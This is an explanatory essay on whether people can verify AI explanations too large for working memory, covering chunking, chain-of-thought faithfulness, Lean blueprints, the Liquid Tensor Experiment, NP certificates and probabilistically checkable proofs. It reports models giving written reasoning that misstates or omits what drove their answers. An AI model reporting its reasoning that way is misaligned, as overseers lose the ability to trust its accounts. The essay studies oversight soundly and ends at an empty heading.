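# Can humans verify explanations of superhuman AI that are too large to hold in working memory?

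## What does it mean to verify an explanation that no one can hold in mind at once?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve problems that no person has solved, and people deciding whether to trust an answer will often ask for an explanation. People have long checked one another's explanations, as when referees read mathematical proofs or auditors go through accounts. But the explanation of an AI's answer can have thousands or millions of parts, and a person can keep only a few items in mind at once. Whether people can still verify an explanation of that size depends partly on how human memory works and partly on what "explanation" and "verify" mean.

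"Superhuman" here means better than the best people at a given task, so a system can be superhuman at one task and ordinary at another. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature that AI systems had superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics, and was puzzled that they were not yet making big discoveries. They have since made some, and checking them is now a practical problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as roughly 17 million lines of computer code, too much for any human to digest.

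### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. Its limits become obvious when someone tries to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

The best-known estimate of the size of working memory comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, "plus or minus two". Miller also asked whether the limit applies to the amount of information or to the number of items. If it applied to information, people should remember many simple items but few that each carry a lot of information. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), and a word drawn at random from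 a list of 1,000 carries about 10, so a person who can repeat seven digits should manage only two or three such words. An experimenter named Hayes read lists aloud at one item per second and found that listeners could repeat about nine binary digits and about five words. This drop was far smaller than a limit on information would produce. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

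A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit. For example, the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are far more than any subject in Sidney Smith's experiment could repeat after one hearing. But if each group of three is replaced with its ordinary number (000 is 0, 001 is 1, and so on up to 111, which is 7), they become 504716, which most people can repeat easily. Smith drilled himself in such codes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Subjects who studied a code for only five or ten minutes gained less than Smith and Miller had expected. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the listener loses part of the next group while still translating the last.

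Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven in different experiments was a coincidence, and later work lowered the figure. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people reach seven by grouping and silently rehearsing the items. When experimenters prevent both, for instance by making subjects repeat an irrelevant word, people recall about four chunks on average. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who could not rehearse recalled only about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

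Psychologists still dispute how to explain these numbers. One theory, as *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains, is that working memory has a fixed number of slots. The rival theory is that it is a shared resource, so people can hold any number of items but hold each one less precisely as the number grows. The dispute hardly matters for an explanation with a million parts. Three, four or seven slots would be far too few, and a resource shared among a million items would hold none of them precisely.

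How experts get round the limit matters more. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reviews the classic evidence from chess. A master who sees a position from a game for five to ten seconds can recall it almost perfectly, while a novice recalls three or four pieces. When the pieces are placed at random, both do badly. Similarly, the most experienced programmers in one study recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 lines of a scrambled one.

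Chase and Ericsson also trained a volunteer, SF, to repeat strings of digits. Over two years and 264 sessions, his span rose from 7 digits to 82. SF was a good long-distance runner and heard groups of three or four digits as running times, such as 3492 as a near-record time for the mile. He then combined these groups into larger ones, and those into still larger ones. His working memory had not grown. His span for letters stayed the same, and he never put more than three or four digit groups together at any level. He stored nearly all of the list in long-term memory and used the hierarchy to find each piece. Another trainee turned digits into dates and times of day but never built such a hierarchy, and never got past about 18 digits, or four groups.

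People may still be able to understand an explanation that no one can hold in mind at once, because they know and use structures much bigger than working memory when those structures break up into familiar groups of familiar groups. People have to acquire that familiarity, as SF did through years of running. An expert would have little advantage in understanding an explanation built from concepts that nobody has yet learned, much as a chess master has little advantage in remembering a random board.

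### Two things called an explanation

When people ask an AI system to explain an answer, they may want an argument, which gives reasons why the answer is correct, or an account of the mechanism, which describes how the model's internal computation produced it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains an example small enough to hold in mind at once. Anthropic's model Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down. When a user asks how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. But when Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit exactly.

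The argument from carrying is sound, even though Claude didn't add the numbers that way. Anyone can go through it (6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 and 5 and 1 make 9) and be certain that the answer is 95. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, however anyone first arrived at the conclusion. Even when someone gets a sum right by a lucky guess, there is a sound argument for the answer. The researchers suggest that Claude's description differs from its computation because the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly and found its own method.

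Conversely, people can have a good explanation of why a model gave an answer without having any reason to believe the answer. Anthropic found a part of the model that becomes active for people the model has learned about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, and that switches off its default refusal to answer. When the researchers artificially activated this part for an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the model answered that Batkin plays chess. Their explanation of this answer is no evidence that he does.

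An argument for an answer is easiest to confuse with a record of how the model computed it when the model writes a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language, before it answers. The chain of thought reads like both. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts it as a faithful record only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, a strict standard that much of what models write does not meet. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which reordering multiple-choice options changed a model's answer, but the written reasoning gave logical-sounding grounds and did not mention the order.

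*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning that omits an influence on the answer is incomplete rather than false, because a few paragraphs compress a very large computation and can't be expected to mention every influence. This is a fair point about omissions in general, but it helps less when the missing influence decided the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, so readers have no grounds for dismissing all of it. Because the computation is so large, nobody could read an account that mirrored every part of it. Any account short enough to read leaves something out, and the reader has to find out whether the omission mattered.

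The kind of explanation a person needs depends on what they will use it for. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore how the model found the proof. But someone who relies on a model for legal work needs to know how it reached its answer, because plausible legal reasoning can mask biases that the model picked up in training, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points out.

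### Is each step right, do the steps add up, and do I see why?

"Verify", like "explanation", is ambiguous. It can mean checking an explanation or understanding it. A reader checks an explanation by determining whether each step is right and whether the steps together establish the claim. Understanding it requires seeing why the claim holds, well enough to restate the reasoning, vary it and apply it elsewhere.

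Suppose an argument has a thousand numbered lines. A few state assumptions, and each of the others is meant to follow from two earlier lines by a stated rule. To check line 612, a reader looks up the two lines it rests on, recalls the rule, and asks whether 612 follows. The three lines and the rule make four chunks, which anyone can hold in working memory if they know the subject well enough to take in each line as a unit. Later lines are no harder to check, because the reader can forget the lines already checked and look them up when needed. At three minutes a line, checking the whole argument takes about fifty hours.

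Suppose a reader checks a thousand-line argument one line at a time. Line 12 assumes that n is an even number, every later line follows correctly, and line 1,000 states the desired result about n. The reader may think that the result holds for every number, although the argument establishes it only for even numbers. A word's meaning could also shift slightly between line 40 and line 900, or the last line could differ slightly from the claim that was supposed to be proved. A reader can find such faults only by comparing distant parts of the argument, and checking a single line doesn't show which parts to compare.

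An explanation is easier to check in a stricter format that lists, next to every line, the assumptions that line depends on. The words "n is even" would then appear next to line 1,000, and the reader would notice them. Much of the work of checking the whole could be done by checking single lines. The reader would still have to judge whether the last line matches the claim people care about. Most explanations, whether written by people or AI systems, do not come in such a format.

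Accounts of a model's mechanism raise a similar difficulty. Even if researchers show that each influence in their diagram of the model is real, the diagram may omit most of what produced the output. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

Someone who has spent fifty hours on the thousand lines and confirmed that they add up knows that the claim is true, but may still have no idea why, or what would happen if one assumption changed. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews in which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich makes this distinction. He says that people need rigorous proofs because intuition can be wrong, but that confirming one's understanding with a proof is different from the understanding itself.

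Philosophers disagree about what it means to understand a proof. An essay in Boston Review quotes two accounts, one in which the reader rationally reconstructs the plan underlying the proof and another in which the reader has the abilities needed to reason successfully. Neither requires anyone to hold a thousand lines in mind. If the plan has five parts, and the reader can expand each into smaller ones as needed, the structure resembles SF's hierarchy of digit groups. This requires that such a plan exists and that someone finds it. Litt, in the same interviews, says people might fail to understand a proof because its author explained it badly or because it is too complex for a person to read in a lifetime. Better writing fixes only the first problem, and a reader may not be able to tell which problem a given proof has.

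### The worry and the hope

Explanations of advanced AI may have to be large. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an advanced model fills terabytes and that nobody should expect to distil its behaviour into a paragraph that fits in short-term memory. If that were possible, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Danger often lies in the rare and awkward cases that a summary may leave out. An AI's arguments for its answers may also be too large to hold in mind. Each step could check out while a flaw is spread across the whole, and the argument could rely on concepts that no expert has learned to chunk. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI-generated arguments "will always look convincing", right or wrong, so a reader's sense of being persuaded would not reveal the flaw.

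The hope is that people can verify an explanation without holding all of it in mind at once. Each step can be small enough for a person or a simple program to judge, paper and computers can store the rest, and a strict format can expose faults between steps. People can come to understand the explanation later, in pieces. Head Topics reports that Leonardo de Moura, who developed Lean, the software that checked the Riemann proof, expects researchers to divide such proofs up and study them part by part. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI systems will eventually surpass people at explaining proofs as well as finding them, and will break down results that no person could have taken in alone.

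## How far do pen, paper and digital scratchpads extend a limited memory?

A scratchpad is any external record, on paper or on a computer, that stores intermediate results for someone who is reasoning. School arithmetic shows how much it can do. To work out 4,738 × 2,965, the school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes sixteen single-digit products. These make four rows, which the person then adds up:

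| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,738 × 5 | 23,690 |
| 4,738 × 60 | 284,280 |
| 4,738 × 900 | 4,264,200 |
| 4,738 × 2,000 | 9,476,000 |
| Total | 14,048,170 |

Someone who does this multiplication without paper and saves the four rows for adding at the end has to hold 19 digits, even leaving out the zeros that only mark the place. Adding each row to a running total and forgetting digits once they are no longer needed takes less memory. But before starting the last row, the person still needs the total so far (4,572,170), all of 4,738, and the 2 they have yet to multiply by. That makes 12 digits to keep in order while working out the next product, well over the usual span of about seven.

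On paper, the first row begins with 5 × 8 = 40, so the person writes 0 and carries 4. Next, 5 × 3 is 15, and the carried 4 makes 19, so they write 9 and carry 1. They need to keep in mind only two digits and a carry, which is never more than 8. Adding the columns is no harder, since they need only a running sum and the next digit. They recall the times table from long-term memory, and the position of each row on the page shows how much its digits are worth.

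With enough paper, time rather than memory limits long multiplication, because the amount a person must hold in mind does not grow with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 single-digit products, but each involves only two digits and a carry. At two seconds each, the products alone take about five and a half hours. For two numbers of a million digits each, they would take more than 60,000 years.

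### Turing's person with a pencil

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, analysed how a person calculates, and justified the analysis by the fact that human memory is limited. In his analysis, the person works on a strip of paper divided into squares, and their next move depends only on the symbols in view and their "state of mind".

Turing assumed that a person can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He also assumed that a person has a finite number of states of mind, because with infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. In the multiplication above, being partway through a row with a 4 to carry is one such state. There are only nine possible carries, so a small number of states is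 enough to multiply numbers of any length.

Turing then split the work into operations too simple to divide further. In each one, the person changes at most one symbol or moves their attention to a nearby square, and may also change their state of mind. A person who seems to need a more complicated state of mind can write more symbols on the paper instead. Turing described a machine that could carry out these operations, and argued that they include every operation people use to compute a number. Nobody can strictly prove this claim, because it equates an informal idea with an exact one, but nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years.

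Turing even found a way to do without the state of mind. A person can stop work, forget all about it and resume later if they leave a note saying how to go on. He imagined someone who does only one step at a sitting, reading the note, carrying out the step and writing the next note. Because everything needed to continue is on paper, a different clerk could do each step and the calculation would still finish correctly, even if none of them knew what it was for.

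The same method works for checking a line-by-line argument of any length, given enough paper and time. But it doesn't guarantee that the person checking understands the argument, since one condition for a mechanical method in Calculemus' *CT thesis* is that it "demands no insight or ingenuity" from whoever carries it out. Turing also showed that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable.

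### Can people understand anything, given enough paper?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch draws a much bolder conclusion from the theory of computation, that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood. He argues that if a superior mind differs from ours only in speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, just as pencil and paper have helped people understand the world for centuries.

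In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divided the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he said a brain can run any program that a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He argued that people can raise both limits, because if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some concepts are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answered that any special hardware for grasping such concepts could only be another computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job.

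Deutsch holds that people understand different things mainly because of software, meaning what they have learned. Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level and could not, for example, total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, if they learned enough of the culture that the subject belongs to. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of it, but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch thought that twin studies leave too many other influences uncontrolled to show this. Even if Deutsch is right, the learning may take years that someone checking an AI's answer may not have.

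Deutsch accepts that time sets limits. He told Patel that people die, and that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 contains roughly 17 million lines of code. At three minutes a line, one person would need about 850,000 hours to check it, or more than 400 years of full-time work.

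Critics add that only a machine with unlimited memory is truly universal, and people don't have unlimited memory. A finite memory rules out some explanations, so a difference in memory size can amount to a difference in kind. Deutsch's defenders can answer that AI systems are finite too, and that people who added the same hardware to their own minds could follow any of an AI's reasoning. That may be true of future people, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide now, with an ordinary brain and a laptop, whether to rely on an AI's answer.

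Another objection is that carrying out steps is different from understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble strings of Chinese characters to pass back. Chinese readers find the answers sensible, but the man understands none of them.

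The Ackermann function illustrates how someone could calculate a result without understanding it. Its rules fit on three lines, but its values grow so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits and A(5, 5) has too many digits to fit in the universe. Someone with an endless notebook and endless time could calculate A(5, 5) by following the rules, but they might have no idea what to make of the answer. To understand a result, a person has to fit it into what they already know, form opinions about it and put it to use, which they can often do without calculating the number.

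A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand a word. Whichever side is right, a mathematician would take little comfort in learning that a proof was understood only by the combined system of mathematician and notes.

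A better defense of Deutsch is that he doesn't equate understanding with following steps. He claims that a brain computes understanding itself, so a person with enough added memory and speed could do it too. But the added hardware would have to work as part of the person's mind, which a notebook does not. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it. Presumably the pencil helped because the important results ended up in Einstein's head, where he could reason with them further.

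Whether people can understand a very large explanation with ordinary paper depends on whether its main points can be condensed enough to fit in working memory. Turing's analysis doesn't settle this, because a universal computer is given its programs, while a person who wants to understand has to find the main points or learn them from someone who has. Deutsch's view that people can always do this is a conjecture.

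### How external aids help

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon compared a list of sentences with a diagram that carried the same information, for example about a system of pulleys and weights. They worked out what a simple problem-solving program would have to do with each. The diagram required much less searching because it placed facts that the program needed together next to each other. This was a theoretical analysis with no human participants.

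In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994), Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman tested people on disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs of different sizes between pegs under strict rules about which disc may go where. In one version the pieces were oranges, and people had to remember the rules about size. In another they were full cups of coffee, and most moves that broke those rules would have spilled the coffee or been physically impossible. The two puzzles were logically the same, but people found the coffee version much easier. They no longer had to remember the rules or check their moves against them, so the cups did more than store information. A strict format for arguments could similarly help readers by making some mistakes impossible to write down.

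*Cognitive Offloading* (2016), by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, reviews research on when people use physical action, such as writing something down or tilting their head to read a rotated page, to reduce the mental work in a task. People write down more as the list they have to remember gets longer. Their choice also depends on how good they believe their memory is, which they often misjudge. They also tend to remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. This matters little when they check an explanation one line at a time, but it could make it much harder to notice that line 900 conflicts with line 40.

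Experts can keep more of the material in their heads. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, in *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995), extended the findings about digit memory to skilled activities such as reading. When experimenters interrupted readers partway through a text with an unrelated task, the readers could resume with little or no loss of comprehension. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that the readers had stored what they had understood so far in long-term memory and kept in mind only a few cues for retrieving it. Like SF's hierarchy of digit groups, this works only for familiar kinds of material.

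### Search, links and blueprints

Turing noticed that references are harder to follow in very long documents. A reader of an ordinary mathematical paper can recognise a theorem by its number at a glance. But if a paper were long enough to contain Theorem 157767733443477, a reader who came across a later reference to it would have to compare the two numbers digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil.

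On a computer, a reader can follow a link straight to a cited theorem and search for every place where a term occurs. But searching requires knowing what to look for. A reader who doesn't suspect a hidden assumption won't search for it, and one who searches for "n is even" will miss the same assumption phrased as "2 divides n".

A dependency graph gives more help. It is a diagram with a box for each statement and arrows that show which statements rest on which others. Mathematicians organise large projects around such graphs when they use Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. They call the graph and its accompanying text a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes as a map of the proof. Patrick Massot, who wrote the standard software for making blueprints, explains in *Coordinating large formalization projects*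 (2025) that a blueprint links ordinary mathematical text to the matching Lean code and shows contributors which pieces they can work on next.

*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a blueprint, for the theorem that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers. It has five boxes. Two hold the definitions of natural numbers and of addition. Two more hold lemmas, which are small results used to prove a larger one: 0 + a = a, and (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1. The last holds the theorem, whose proof uses the first lemma to deal with zero and the second to get from each number to the next. Someone proving either lemma needs only the definitions.

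Mathematicians have usually drawn a blueprint's dependency arrows by hand, so the blueprint can stop matching the code as people revise the proof. Zhu and colleagues wrote software that works out the dependencies from the code. When they converted several large projects to use it, they found inconsistencies in the existing blueprints.

Blueprints can also become too large to take in. Massot notes that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too big for a single dependency graph. He considers it crucial that someone divides the project into pieces, states the result needed from each piece and reviews the contributions. That person needs a good idea of how the whole proof fits together before the blueprint exists.

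### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The best-documented example of a proof too large for its author's memory is one by Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces, the usual setting for studying continuity, with objects that behave better in algebra. They needed a difficult theorem to show that the approach also worked for a large part of analysis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, Scholze worked out the proof in one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. By Thursday only one piece was missing. He finished on Friday despite a hangover, because he would have no time at the weekend and doubted that he could rebuild the argument in his head on Monday.

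Scholze was still unsure that the proof was right after writing it down, so in December 2020 he challenged users of proof assistants to check it. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, which set out the challenge, he wrote that he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and that every study group he knew of had stopped before reaching this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without rereading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. Top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture before it was found to contain a fatal mistake.

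Johan Commelin took up the challenge in Lean. Commelin (2023), in *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, recalls that just writing out the statement of the part that worried Scholze most took a month. About fifteen people then worked on its proof and finished it within six months of the challenge. The rest took another year, and the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the project's completion on 14 July 2022.

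No contributor had to keep the whole proof in mind. Commelin and Topaz (2023) explain in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that the team relied on abstraction boundaries, which separate what an object does from how it is built. Mathematicians use such a boundary whenever they apply a theorem without going through its proof. In Lean, a contributor could state a result and write "sorry" in place of the missing proof. Others could use the result immediately, while Lean tracked what still needed proving. Quanta Magazine reports that Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student, saw a request for help with Gordan's lemma, which was close to his own field, and spent a week on it.

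In a passage that Commelin and Topaz quote, Scholze later wrote that while looking for the proof he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'". RAM is a computer's short-term memory. He thought readers of the proof would have the same problem, and said Lean had helped people find their way through it.

The team found only small errors, although one had Scholze "sweating a little bit", as he wrote in a later post that Commelin quotes. Scholze also admitted that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why his own argument worked. As the team worked through the geometry around Gordan's lemma, he realised that the key step turns a problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers. The detailed record gave him the chance to see this, but picking out the key step from everything else required deep knowledge of the subject.

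Others gained less understanding of the proof. When Scholze asked himself who understood it now besides its authors, he named the computer and Commelin. Commelin says that his understanding grew gradually with Lean's help. According to Lean (2026), a presentation about the software, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

The project's records kept everything in order and made each piece easy to find, but nobody had time to read it all. Commelin and Topaz count several thousand definitions behind the statement of the main theorem alone. Anyone can look up any of them, but Commelin considers it unrealistic to check them all by hand. The team instead wrote short files of examples to show that the main objects behave as mathematicians expect.

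It is also hard to record how strongly the parts of an argument affect each other. Scholze told Quanta Magazine that his proof had many moving parts, and that when he changed one, it was hard to know which others would move and by how much. An arrow in a dependency graph shows that one lemma uses another, but not how much the lemma being used could change before the one relying on it failed. Lean can trace these arrows only because people have already written every step in its language. When an AI explains its answer in ordinary prose, readers have to work out which parts depend on which, and they may miss an important connection.

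## Is checking an explanation always easier than finding one?

Even when every step of an explanation is recorded, someone has to find time to check it. The usual reason for hope is that checking an explanation takes much less work than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm within a few minutes that a finished grid follows the rules. Computer scientists have studied this gap since the early 1970s. They can define exactly what makes an answer easy to check, but they have not proved that any such answer is hard to find.

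### Answers that come with a certificate

A certificate is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. Take a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables and 400 clauses such as "x3 is true, or x17 is false, or x58 is true". The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values to the variables makes all 400 clauses true. There are 2^100 assignments, about 1.27 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. But if someone proposes an assignment as a certificate, anyone can check it by reading each clause once and looking up three values. At five seconds a clause, this takes just over half an hour, and the checker can forget each clause before reading the next.

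In practice, good programs rule out huge numbers of assignments at once and solve most formulas of this size easily. But for the hardest formulas, the time that every known method takes rises steeply with the size of the formula.

This problem, 3SAT, belongs to a class called NP. In *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006) define NP as the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The certificate's length and the checking time must be polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Whether P equals NP is unknown, but most experts believe that the classes differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to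 find.

Mathematical proofs fit the same pattern, since a proof is a certificate for a theorem. Radhakrishnan and Sudan give an example they learned from Joe Kilian, which starts with the claim that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof of at most 10,000 pages. A computer can quickly turn this claim into three enormous whole numbers N, L and U, such that the claim is true exactly when N has a divisor between L and U. Writing out the three numbers might take a million pages, but the certificate is just that divisor, which a computer can check with one division. Someone who saw that the division left no remainder would know that the hypothesis was true without having learned anything about prime numbers.

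The definition of NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. If no assignment satisfies a formula, nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof of this. This matters for AI because people often want to know that something never happens, for instance that no input makes a program leak a password. One input that leaks the password proves that the program is unsafe, but there may be no equally short proof that it is safe.

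A language model can also learn to check answers without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes training a small model to tell whether a route through a network of points visits every point once and returns to the start. The model judged routes through new networks almost perfectly, but could not produce a single correct route.

### The refutation of October 2026

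Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. The hypothesis is that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that their AI models had found. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and the company published it ten days later, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

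Ignoring a constant factor in the exponent, the new algorithms take 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that this exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false. The exponent still grows faster than n^0.99, or n raised to any other power below 1. In a polynomial-time algorithm it could grow no faster than a multiple of log n, so the new algorithms are far from showing that P equals NP. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard. Brunner and colleagues found that many of these results still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older and more cautious hypothesis from 1990.

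*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the saving to every kind of certificate. If a certificate takes t steps to check, a computer can find out whether one exists in about 2^(t log log t / √log t) steps, again ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. Searching therefore takes fewer steps than people had believed, but still vastly more than checking.

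The new algorithms make no difference for a formula with 100 variables. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. Even after improving the method, Majdoddin put the figure for general 3SAT at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also estimated that no algorithm on the same general plan could beat the older ones below about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

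### Testing a proof by reading a few bits

Checking a certificate normally means reading all of it, and one person can't read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Reading a few lines at random is unreliable, because a "proof" of a false claim may have just one bad line, like the trick proofs that 1 = 2, many of which divide by zero at a single step. Someone who reads twenty random lines out of 17 million has about a 1 in 850,000 chance of finding it. Madhu Sudan explains in the survey *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* that some unsatisfiable formulas have assignments that satisfy every clause except one, so a reader who tests a random clause will almost always miss the failure.

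The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, shows that a different format avoids this problem. An author can rewrite any formal proof so that a reader can test it by reading only a few bits at randomly chosen positions. The number of bits is the same for a proof of ten pages as for one of ten million. A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, each test finds an error at least half the time, whatever the author has written. The probability that twenty independent tests all miss the error is therefore at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million.

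According to Radhakrishnan and Sudan, each test in the original construction read about a million bits. Johan Håstad later reduced this to three bits, and the chance of catching an error can be made arbitrarily close to one half. Three bits fit easily in working memory, although a computer has to work out which three to read and how they should relate.

The format spreads any error across the whole text. Early constructions did this with algebra. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so replacing one line with another changes almost every point on it. Curves with more complicated equations behave similarly, and the constructions encode a proof as values on such curves.

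Irit Dinur later found a simpler method. It starts by turning the claim into a network of points and links. If the claim has a proof, someone can colour the points with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Otherwise, every colouring leaves at least one bad link, but perhaps only one in a million. The method then builds a new network, larger by a constant factor, in which the smallest possible share of bad links is at least twice as large. It repeats this until the share reaches a fixed proportion, which takes no more than about twenty rounds if the share starts at one in a million. A reader can then check the colours at the two ends of a random link, which takes four bits, and have a fixed chance of finding a bad link if the claim has no proof.

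The new format makes proofs longer. Sudan optimistically estimated that Håstad's version would lengthen a proof of length n to about n to the power of a million. Dinur's construction reduces this to n times a power of log n, but the length still depends heavily on that power. For a proof of a billion bits, log n is about 30, so squaring it makes the proof about 900 times longer, while raising it to the tenth power makes it about 590 trillion times longer. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) gives a construction similar in length to Dinur's that also hides the content of the proof from a reader who makes a limited number of queries.

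The author also has to write the entire proof in an exact logical language before converting it, and most explanations are far from that form. The author has to finalize the text before the reader chooses which bits to check, because otherwise the author could make up each bit on request to suit the reader's questions. A reader who has checked sixty bits knows that the claim is almost certainly true but doesn't learn why.

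### The program that halts

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), has objected that all this reasoning relies on a preselected set of problems. NP is by definition the class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that finding an answer can be harder than checking it when checking is easy.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial to do, since a single instruction to print "hello" is enough, but impossible to check in general, because no method can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose that someone had such a method. They could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and predicts whether that program would halt if it ran on its own text. If the method predicts that it would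 halt, the contrary program runs forever. Otherwise, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method is wrong about at least one program.

A specific program can also be hard to judge. Suppose a program derives consequences from the standard axioms of arithmetic, one after another, and stops if it reaches a contradiction. Mathematicians expect it to run forever, but Kurt Gödel showed that they can't prove this from those axioms alone unless the axioms are contradictory.

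Critics replied that nobody needs to check every possible program. A customer who asks for a program that halts has to check only the one they receive, and the programmer can supply a certificate that it halts, such as a counter that starts at 100, drops by one each time the program repeats a step, and ends the program at zero. If the programmer instead sends the program about arithmetic, the customer can reject it and ask for a clearer one.

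This is a good reply if the author cooperates. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), which is about formal languages, explains why cooperation matters. Someone judging examples must deal with whatever they are given, including hard cases that someone generating an example could avoid. The generator's advantage shrinks when the task has strict requirements. For example, writing a program that halts is easy, but writing one that also solves a famous problem is much harder.

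*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that if a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can find it can also check other people's answers by comparing them with it. Someone may be able to produce a correct answer without being able to judge a different one when the question has many. Questions that ask for a proof, a design or a plan usually do.

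### Can people check what an AI produces?

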